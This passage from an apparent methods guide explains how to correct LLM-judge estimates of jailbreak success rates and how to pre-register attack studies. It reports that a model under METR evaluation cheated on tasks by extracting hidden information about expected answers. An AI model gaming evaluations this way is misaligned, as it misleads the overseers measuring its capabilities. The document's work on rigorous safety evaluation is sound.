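A simpler correction multiplies the judged rate by the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does this, and Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends that papers report attack success rates (ASRs) corrected for precision.

In the calibration set above, the judge flagged 95 harmful and 15 harmless outputs, so its precision was 95/110, or 86%. Multiplying a judged rate of 20% by 86% gives 17%, almost three times the Rogan-Gladen estimate of 6%.

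Most of the gap arises because precision depends on how common harmful outputs are. Harmful outputs make up half of the calibration set. If only 6% of the test outputs are harmful, the same judge has more harmless outputs to flag wrongly and far fewer harmful ones to flag correctly, so its precision falls to about 30%.

Using the right precision would remove most of the error, but the corrected rate would still be too low because the correction doesn't add back the harmful outputs that the judge missed. The remaining error would be small with a sensitivity of 95%, but with a sensitivity of 60%, the corrected rate would be only 60% of the true rate.

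A precision correction is therefore defensible as a lower bound, provided people have checked a random sample of the flagged outputs from the same attack on the same model. Precision measured on a published set of labelled outputs, or on another attack, doesn't justify even a lower bound.

### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) treats the human labels as the main measurement. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs and the judge labels all of them.

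1. Researchers draw 100 of the outputs at random, and people label them. They find 20 harmful outputs, so the estimate from human labels alone is 20%.
2. The judge had flagged 31 of those 100 outputs, and 297 of the other 900, or 33%.
3. By the judge's measure, the random 100 contained slightly fewer harmful outputs than the rest. The researchers add the difference of 2 points to the human estimate, which gives 22%.

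In symbols, the estimate is

human-labelled rate + (judged rate on the other outputs − judged rate on the human-labelled outputs)

The judge in this example flags far too many outputs, but it does so in both parts of the bracket, so the excess cancels out on average. The correction doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the bracket by a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best weight for yes-or-no labels as

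λ = [n/(n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

where m is the number of human-labelled outputs and n is the number of others. In the example λ is about 0.54, so the adjustment shrinks from 2 points to 1 and the estimate is 21%. For a judge that carries no information, J and λ are both zero, and the estimate is simply the human-labelled rate.

### Assumptions and precision of the two methods

PPI assumes that the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under test. Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the labelled outputs and the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues emphasise this difference because researchers often label a calibration set once and then reuse it for test sets with different success rates. In their simulation, Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased but PPI did not when the true rate was 50% in the test set and varied from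 25% to 75% in the calibration set.

The calibration set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs shows how large the bias can be:

| Method | What must carry over to the test set | Result when the judge flags 60% | Result when it flags 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 56% | 6% |
| PPI | The gap between judged and true rates | 55% | 15% |
| Multiplying by precision | Precision, with no misses | 52% | 17% |

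All three methods roughly agree when about half the test outputs are harmful, as in the calibration set, but only Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer when few are harmful.

If the human-labelled outputs are a random sample, though, PPI is more precise. Chen and colleagues prove that its variance in large samples is lower than that of Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. (Fitting the true rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood does equally well in large samples.) In the example with 1,000 outputs, their formulas give these standard errors:

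| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 100 human labels alone | 4.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.6 points |
| PPI | 3.8 points |
| PPI++ | 3.0 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge, because dividing by J magnifies errors in its inputs. PPI++ gives the same precision as about 176 human labels.

The gap in width between Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ intervals grows as judges get less accurate. Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 outputs with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

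They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies. They treated a random 10% of the votes as human labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 predict the rest. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen. For some pairs of models, uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate.

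PPI++ clearly beat Rogan-Gladen in that test, but it may not have beaten the human labels alone. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and an ordinary 90% interval from that many labels would be about 24 to 26 points wide. So the judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing. The proofs about PPI++ hold for large samples, and with a few dozen labels the error in estimating λ can outweigh the benefit of a weak judge.

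### Calibration shared between two systems

Labelling a separate calibration set for every model and attack is expensive, so researchers may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and apply them to all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ with a calibration set borrowed from another model is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen.

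Sharing has a simple effect on a comparison. Both corrected rates subtract the same false-positive rate, which cancels out, leaving

corrected difference = judged difference / J

Correcting two attacks' rates with a shared calibration set divides the difference between them by a positive number. This makes the difference larger but can't change its sign, so it can't fix a ranking that the judge got wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that a judge with different error rates on two attacks can reverse their order.

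Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. In one set of simulations, J was always 0.05 higher for one model than for the other. This gap was enough to make the shared Rogan-Gladen intervals miss the true difference too often at moderate values of J, and they missed it more often as J fell. In another set, J was 0.3 for the first model and higher for the second. Once the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw judge scores. PPI++ with separate calibration sets stayed near 95% coverage in both sets of simulations, although the simulated data suited its assumptions.

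A test on real data went worse. It used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers, to compare two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether it led to the right one. On the biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
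|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction increased the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4 31B. Both corrected intervals excluded the true value by a wide margin. The shared correction used Qwen's calibration set for both models, although J was much lower on Gemma's answers (0.09 and 0.18) than on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

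PPI++ got the sign right with the same number of human labels, but its estimates were about 9 or 10 points too high. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ depends mostly on the human-labelled questions. The random split of questions was the same for both judges, so one unlucky split could explain much of the excess in both columns.

Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, J for each system and the difference in J between systems, both with intervals. In biology, they gave a clear warning. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration still produced significant false differences of 6 and 9 points. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signs and does not claim that passing them makes a shared calibration set safe.

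A raw difference can also be right by luck. On the law questions, Mistral Large's judgments gave the two models accuracies of 72% and 70%, but the true figures were 33% and 31%. The raw difference was almost exactly right because both estimates were too high by about 39 points.

All of Fiedler's intervals come from the bootstrap, which Arawjo warns against in samples of fewer than 100. The biology calibration set had about 239 questions, but the judge's specificity on Gemma's answers depended on only the about 45 that Gemma got wrong. The problem would be worse in a smaller study. If the judge is right on all 30 human-labelled outputs, it is also right on every output in each bootstrap resample, so the interval allows for no judge error. The adjusted Rogan-Gladen interval avoids this by adding a wrong verdict to each group. For PPI, Arawjo suggests adding one invented false positive and one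 invented miss per condition, and disclosing them.

### Significance tests on raw judge scores

Papers often check a judge against some human labels, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this practice and found that it produces many false positives, meaning significant differences between conditions that are really equal. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", about 37% of tests gave a false positive instead of the expected 5%.

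Higher agreement reduced the risk for yes-or-no labels. But for ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 and returned to 5% only above 0.99.

A judge can agree closely with people and still be slightly biased towards one condition. Suppose two attacks both truly succeed on 30% of outputs, and a judge has a sensitivity of 95% on both. Its specificity is 95% on the first attack's outputs and 90% on the second's. Kappa is above 0.8 for both, but the expected judged rates are 32.0% and 35.5%. With 5,000 outputs per attack, this false difference has a p-value of about 0.0002, and collecting more outputs would tend to lower the p-value further.

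Arawjo also demonstrates the problem on real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six models scored the essays, and the average of their scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters. A test on the raw model scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but a test on the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, a test corrected by PPI gave p = 0.31. When the choice of which essays to label was repeated at random 300 times, the corrected test was significant 15 times (5%).

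Arawjo concludes that the correction is necessary no matter how high the agreement looks. Subtracting the judge's average bias and then testing the adjusted scores is not enough, because this treats the bias as exact even though it is estimated from a small sample.

### How many labels to buy

The value of a judge under PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. Arawjo gives the effective number of human labels as

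effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

where m is the number of human labels and N is the total number of outputs. Arawjo's rules of thumb are to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half, and to drop the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. For yes-or-no labels these correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.6 and 0.4. Even a ρ² of 0.4 may not justify the trouble in a small study, since 30 human labels among 300 outputs would be worth only 17 more.

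*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) takes a more favorable view of weak judges, arguing that even a modest correlation reduces the number of human reviews needed. The two positions differ mainly on whether a small reduction is worth the cost of a judge.

In attack papers, ρ² also depends on the attack's success rate. The judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85% has a ρ² of 0.48 when 20% of outputs are harmful but only 0.20 when 5% are, although J is 0.80 in both cases. A judge that is useful on a poorly defended model may therefore be barely worth using on a well-defended one, so researchers should calculate ρ² at the success rate they expect.

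The formula can also be used to plan how many human labels to collect. Estimating a true rate of 20% to within 5 points takes about 246 human labels without a judge, but about 136 with 2,000 outputs scored by the judge and a ρ² of 0.48.

Arawjo's software does not report judge-corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. These minimums are too low when successes are rare. If 6% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 15 will contain no harmful outputs about 40% of the time, and a random sample of 30 will contain none about 16% of the time.

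Most studies probably spend too little on human labels and too much on having the model judge more outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that a budget is best divided when the share of the variance that comes from calibration equals the share of the money spent on human labels. In one example with 1,000 prompts and 50 human labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from calibration, and the best design would have labelled about 17% of the prompts by hand instead of 5%.

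### Which outputs people should label

For PPI, researchers should label a simple random sample of the outputs from each model and attack. If the attacks share prompts, the sample should cover the same prompts for every attack so that the comparison stays paired. Researchers must also develop the judge's instructions on outputs outside this calibration set. If they adjust the instructions after seeing the judge's mistakes in the set, the judge will appear more accurate than it is.

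Rogan-Gladen allows researchers to choose how many harmful and harmless outputs to include, for example by drawing on outputs that people have already labelled. Lee and colleagues show that the best ratio of harmless to harmful outputs is roughly

(1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

For the judge in the first example, the ratio is about 1 when the judge flags 60% of outputs and about 7 when it flags 20%. At a low success rate nearly all outputs are harmless, so the false-positive rate matters most. They suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind before choosing the ratio.

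Researchers may prefer to sample by the judge's verdict, because a random sample contains few harmful outputs when an attack rarely works. They then have to weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 outputs, and people label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones, finding 40 harmful outputs among the flagged and 5 among the unflagged. Each labeled output represents 2 outputs if it was flagged and 18 if it wasn't, so the full set contains about 80 harmful outputs that the judge flagged and 90 that it missed. The judge's sensitivity is therefore about 47%, not the 89% (40 of 45) that the unweighted labels would give. The weighted counts also give a corrected success rate of about 17% (170 of 1,000) without either formula.

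*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used a sample of this kind. Its team labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand, and for the two models with the most successful attacks it balanced the sample between judged successes and judged failures. The judge missed 33% of the true successes on biology prompts and 11.4% on cyber prompts. Rates from a balanced sample need weighting to represent all attempts, but a gap this large is a good reason to check a judge's errors by subject as well as by model.

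When an attack makes many tries per prompt, human labelers should check the judge's final verdict on each prompt rather than its verdicts on single replies. False positives accumulate over many tries, so if the success rate within 100 tries is corrected using the judge's specificity on single replies, most of the false successes could remain.

### When to label everything by hand

Labelling every output by hand is better if the test set is small. In the first example, people labelled 200 outputs to correct the judge's verdicts on 100 others. Labelling those 100 directly would have taken half as many labels, and if 6 were harmful, the Wilson interval would have been 3% to 12%, compared with 0% to 19% after the correction. Using the judge in that example makes sense only if the 200 labels already existed or will be reused for many more tests.

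Lee and colleagues work out when a Rogan-Gladen estimate based on m calibration labels and unlimited judged outputs is more precise than an estimate from m human labels on the test outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. With both at 90%, the judge improves precision only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. With both at 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

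These limits don't apply to PPI++, which in large samples is never less precise than using the human labels alone. But when successes are rare, it may save very little labelling. It is often a better use of the same effort to check every flagged output by hand, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones. The unflagged outputs matter even if none in the sample are harmful, because finding none in 100 is compatible with nearly 4% of all unflagged outputs being harmful.

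Arawjo also advises against using a judge if people would not agree well on the labels. Neither correction can help then, because both treat the human labels as correct.

### What to report

A paper could report a result based on a judge as follows: "The judge flagged 60 of 100 outputs (60%). Corrected with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the success rate is 56% (95% interval 43% to 69%). On 200 human-labelled outputs from the same model and attack, the judge's sensitivity was 95/100 and its specificity 85/100. The interval includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts, the sampling of replies and the choice of calibration outputs."

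The raw counts let readers apply another correction, or redo this one with better estimates of the judge's errors. A paper should give the sensitivity and specificity, with counts, separately for each model and attack it compares. If it uses one calibration set for all of them, it should say so and justify the choice by reporting the difference in J with its interval. Arawjo's checklist for PPI adds ρ², the effective number of labels, how the researchers sampled the outputs, how many people labelled each output and how well the labellers agreed.

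A paper should report the judge's exact version, prompt and settings because the calibration applies only to that combination. If the developer updates the model, researchers can reuse the human labels, but they have to run the new version on the same labeled outputs and estimate its errors again.

A paper should state which sources of error its interval leaves out, as well as which it covers. No interval in this example accounts for mistakes in the human labels or for differences in the judge's behaviour between the calibration and test outputs. If J is low or clearly differs between systems, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

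## Which outcomes and analyses should be fixed in advance?

Researchers should choose a study's primary outcome, judge, test prompts, attack budget and analysis before they see any results. They should also decide how to count errors and refusals, when to stop and which models to report. If they decide afterwards, they can unintentionally make the choices that favour their claim, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that selection.

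### Choices that can move a result

Suppose researchers can choose from two judges, two thresholds for success, three sets of prompts, four attack budgets and three ways of treating errors. These choices give 144 possible success rates for one attack on one model. Many of them may be defensible, but a paper will report only a few.

How a paper counts errors and refusals can greatly change the success rate it reports. If an attack on 100 prompts produces 40 harmful replies, 20 harmless replies, 20 refusals and 20 crashed runs, its success rate is 40% of all prompts, 50% of completed runs or 67% of replies that weren't refusals. A refusal is a failed attack, so the 67% measures only how often the attack succeeds when the model doesn't refuse. Crashes are harder to classify, because some come from network faults unrelated to the attack and others from safeguards that cut the connection to stop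 it.

The choice of test items can also change the result. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks.

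Researchers can also produce a spurious significant difference by choosing when to stop collecting data. Suppose two attacks are equally good, and a team tests for a difference after every 100 prompts, up to 500, stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05. The team will report a significant difference in about 14% of such studies, instead of the 5% expected from a single test at the end.

Leaving out models has a similar effect. If an attack has a true success rate of 50% on each of ten models, and the team tests each model on 50 prompts, the three highest rates will average nearly 58% when the results are independent.

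Even the choice of success measure can determine the conclusion. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely social media posts would spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts was close to 100% accurate. With the same data, a model that predicted the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variance. The first task was easy because very few posts reached ten reposts, so a researcher who tried both could report only the accuracy figure and present it as a success.

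### The best of 20 equal variants

Suppose a team tries 20 variants of an attack on 50 prompts each, and every variant has a true success rate of 50%. Each variant's observed rate has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring variant will have an observed rate of about 63%.

An ordinary confidence interval for the best-scoring variant's success rate is misleading. The Wilson interval for 32 successes out of 50 runs from 50.1% to 75.9%, which just excludes the true rate of 50%. Any one variant has about a 3% chance of scoring 32 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 variants does so is about 48%.

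The table shows the best variant's expected score when every variant's true rate is 50%.

| Variants tried | 50 prompts each | 200 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% | 54% |

If all the variants use the same prompts, their scores rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the best of 20 variants on 50 prompts would score about 59%.

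Selection also distorts comparisons with older attacks. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. In the first example, a team that compares the best of 20 versions of a new attack with one version of an old attack will find that the new one leads by 13 points on average, even if the two attacks are equally good.

The bias is strongest when researchers select the best result separately for every item. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR built a "composite" agent that matched the best agent on each task. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR built it to see how long a horizon its tasks could measure, and warned that the figure was biased upward because it used whichever agent had been luckiest on each task.

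### A development set and one final run

The remedy is to choose the attack on one set of prompts, the development set, and measure its success rate on another, the held-out set. Researchers can try as many variants, settings and judge instructions as they like on the development set. They then fix these choices and run the chosen attack once on the held-out set. In the example of 20 equally effective variants, the winner would average 50% on the held-out prompts.

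Using separate prompts for development and the final run reduces precision only slightly. With 200 prompts, a team could use 50 for development and 150 for the final run. At a rate of 50%, the margin of error would be 8.0 points, compared with 6.9 points with all 200. The wider margin is worth accepting because choosing the best of 20 variants on the same 200 prompts used for the estimate would inflate that variant's rate by an average of 6.6 points.

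The split between development and test sets must keep related prompts together. If rewordings of one request appear in both sets, an attack tuned to that request has an advantage in the final run. A team with 50 requests in four wordings each should therefore put all four wordings of a request in the same set.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar procedure for evaluating AI agents. Staff use a small development set to choose the software around the model and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. They still use some judgement after that point, because they sometimes have to repair broken tasks or restart runs.

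A held-out set works only once for a given claim. If researchers adjust the attack after a disappointing final result and rerun it, the held-out prompts become development prompts. Hofman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who sees poor test accuracy, changes the model to reduce overfitting and tests again. The second figure is not an unbiased estimate, even if the change was sensible. The researcher needs fresh test data, or should report both results and explain what changed between them.

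### Primary and secondary outcomes

The primary outcome is the result that researchers choose, before seeing the data, as the basis for a study's main claim. For an attack paper, it might be "the difference between attacks A and B in success within ten tries on 150 held-out prompts". Naming only "attack success" would leave open how to count successes, which prompts to use and what to compare.

Secondary outcomes are other results the researchers planned to examine, such as success rates on other models or in separate categories. Exploratory results come from questions that arose later or that the plan did not treat as tests. Both can be interesting, but researchers should not use them to replace a primary outcome that turned out badly.

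A single primary test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. When a claim could rest on any of several tests, false positives accumulate. If five attacks are all equal to a baseline and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Three common corrections reduce this risk:

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result.
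- Holm starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on. It stops at the first one that fails.
- Benjamini-Hochberg compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/5. It finds the largest p-value that passes and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant.

Suppose a paper compares five attacks with the baseline. The table gives the threshold for each p-value, with significant results in bold.

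| Attack | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | **0.010** | **0.010** | **0.010** |
| B | 0.012 | 0.010 | **0.0125** | **0.020** |
| C | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | **0.030** |
| D | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four attacks would count as better than the baseline. The corrections leave one, two or three.

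Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false positive to 5%. Holm finds at least as many significant results, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values, but Bonferroni is easy to apply to intervals. For example, Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, compared two pairs of interventions on a small language model and used 97.5% intervals instead of 95% ones.

Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the average share of significant results that are false. It allows some false positives in order to find more real differences, and its guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related. It suits a search through many categories for ones worth studying further. Holm is the better choice when a paper's main claim is that a particular attack beats the baseline.

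The correction depends on which tests are in the group, so researchers also have to fix the group in advance. Attack D's result is significant if a paper reports it alone, but not if the paper also includes the other four attacks.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) separate primary from exploratory tests in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API, with and without web search, on 401 prompts from two safety benchmarks. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to a named group of primary tests, covering accuracy, consistency between runs, wording and citations. They treated other tests, including those on one benchmark alone, as exploratory and reported uncorrected p-values for them. They also excluded refusals from the accuracy figures and reported them separately, which made almost no difference because only six of the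 4,812 responses were refusals.

The way of accessing the model had no significant effect on consistency across both benchmarks (corrected p = 0.071). On one of them, SafetyBench, the uncorrected p-value was 0.031, and a test of whether the effect changed with web search gave p = 0.008. Encarnación and colleagues suggest that this reflects a stable effect, but exploratory tests can't support that conclusion. The SafetyBench finding is better treated as a hypothesis to test on new prompts.

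### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial of AI assistance in biology shows why it matters whether an analysis was planned or added later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants spent eight weeks using harmless materials to do tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

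The registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 (p = 0.759). Only nine people completed the tasks, far fewer than planned for, so the trial could not rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model to results from all five tasks. It estimated that language models increase success by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is a prediction for a "typical" task of this kind, so it doesn't contradict the primary result, which is about completing the core sequence. For the core sequence, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

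The paper carefully records when the team settled each part of the analysis:

| Decision | When the team made it |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome and a one-sided test | Registered before the participants began |
| Full analysis plan | Registered during the study, before unblinding |
| Change from a z-test to Fisher's exact test | Before unblinding |
| Lower threshold for success in virus production | After the study ended, before unblinding |
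| Bayesian model of all five tasks | After the planned analysis |

After the study ended, the team lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. The team did this before unblinding, when analysts learn which participants belonged to which group. Such a large change at that stage would normally look suspicious, but people who don't know the groups can't easily choose a threshold that favours one.

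Attack researchers could copy this by replacing attack names with codes until they have settled the exclusions and the judge's threshold. An output's style may still reveal the attack, so this protection is weaker than in the trial.

The secondary results need more caution. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, arguing that each measured a distinct skill. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025), but the Holm correction would have required the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125. Restricting the analysis to these participants also weakens the balance that randomisation created. The planned comparison of success rates provides only suggestive evidence, so the conclusion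 that language models "did improve" cell culture rests on supporting and exploratory analyses, including one of time to completion.

The post-hoc model is still useful because it uses more of the data than the primary test, and Hong and colleagues clearly label it as post hoc. But its interval is consistent with no benefit, so "1.4 times uplift" is a reason to run a larger trial, not a confirmed effect.

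### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, a decision about scoring changed one model's result far more than its confidence interval suggested. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some runs, for example, it extracted hidden information about the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

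| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR calls counting cheating as failure its "standard methodology". It mentions no pre-registration for this evaluation, but it had already used the rule in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which supports the description. In that report, METR gave 2 hours 42 minutes when cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted as success. The 11.3 hours is therefore the closest to a primary result, and the other two figures show how sensitive it is to the rule.

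METR had a written rule for rescoring runs that involved cheating before the runs began, but could apply it only afterward. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide which ones to rescore. The rule limits the reviewers' discretion, but they can still disagree about what counts as cheating. For a stricter test, they could use development runs to settle the definition, then classify the final runs without seeing how each decision changes the estimate.

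Fixing a rule in advance also doesn't make it suitable for every model. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate by about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and more than twentyfold for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure could understate its ability. Dropping those runs left no data for several informative long tasks. METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measure of the model's capabilities, which is better than defending the standard estimate because its rule was chosen first.

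Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of rule. The first has an upper bound of 40 hours, well below both of the other estimates. When the choice of rule changes the result this much, a paper should report the result under each plausible rule and mark the one that was planned.

### The case for pre-registration

Pre-registration is a public, time-stamped record of hypotheses, outcomes and analysis made before the data are collected. Hofman and colleagues argue that it lets readers see which parts of an analysis were planned and which planned results are missing from the paper. Researchers can still change their plans, but readers can see that they did. Websites such as OSF and AsPredicted time-stamp the record and let researchers keep it private until they are ready to release it.

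For predictive modeling, Hofman and colleagues propose registering the study in two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, how they will divide and filter the data, the measures of success and the baselines. By this point they may have examined the data's structure, but not relationships between the inputs and the outcome. They register again after choosing a model and before running it on the test set.

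The two stages fit attack papers well. Before development, a team can register the type of harm, the source of prompts, the judge and the budget. Before the final run, it can register the finished attack, the held-out prompts and the exact analysis.

Researchers can also register what they expect to find. Before the biology trial's results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the trial's organisers also wanted forecasters to record how the result would change their estimates of biological risk. These records make it harder for people to claim later that a surprising result was obvious or that it would never have affected their view.

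### Exploration, new models and adaptive attackers

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments for and against pre-registration as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic mainly worries that pre-registration would favour confirmatory over exploratory research. Many language-model studies begin with curiosity about how a model behaves, and the most interesting pattern may be one that nobody thought to list in advance. The same applies to red-teaming that looks for any failure at all.

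The supporter replies that researchers wouldn't have to register exploratory work, and could relabel a planned study as exploratory if it changed direction. This answers most of the worry, provided reviewers don't treat "exploratory" as a mark of poor quality. If they do, researchers will have a reason to explore in secret and then register what they found.

Clinical researchers have a clear deadline for registering, which is before the first patient receives treatment. Language researchers often use public data sets, and the sceptic also raises the possibility that they examined the data before registering. If an honest registration required new data, most studies would not qualify.

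This objection applies less to attack papers because their data are the model's outputs, which don't exist until someone runs the attack, even if the prompts are public. A team can therefore preregister a test of a new attack on an old set of prompts, as long as it hasn't already tried the attack on them. Published results for other attacks may still reveal which prompts are easy, which is a reason to hold out some new prompts.

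A simple time-stamped plan requires no peer review, and a team that has already chosen its prompts and analysis should be able to write them down in hours. This addresses another objection, that a peer-reviewed plan would delay experiments on language models, which take less time than clinical trials.

Models also change while a study is under way. One of the researchers on the biology trial, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models released during the trial. To allow for this, the researchers defined the treatment as access to the leading models of three companies. Participants could then use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out, but the result described a changing set of models rather than any single one. An attack paper can instead register a rule, such as "the developer's most capable public model on the first day of the final run", and test that version throughout.

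The most specific objection is that adaptive attackers change their method in response to the defence, so nobody can write down every step of the attack in advance. A defence tested only against fixed attacks may also look stronger than it is. But researchers can still fix the budget, prompts, judge and analysis. Within that budget, the attack can adapt to the model's replies on a held-out prompt, because a real attacker could do the same. The researchers must not, however, redesign the attack halfway through the held-out prompts and then report one combined rate as if it had been the same throughout.

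A registration for an adaptive attack could be as short as this:

"The primary outcome is the difference in success rate between attacks A and B on 150 held-out requests. For each request, an attack may send the model up to 20 messages and must submit one reply for labelling. Two people label every submitted reply under the attached criterion, without knowing which attack produced it, and a third settles disagreements. Refusals count as failures. We will repeat a request once after a technical error and count a second error as a failure. We will finish all 150 requests before analysing any results, and report a 95% Bonett-Price interval for the paired difference. Results by category are exploratory."

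### What a private log can prove

Some teams can't publish a plan in advance, for example because it would reveal an unreleased model or an unfixed weakness. They can keep a private log instead and publish it with the paper. The log's value as evidence that the plan preceded the results depends on who dated it and whether the plan could have been altered afterward.

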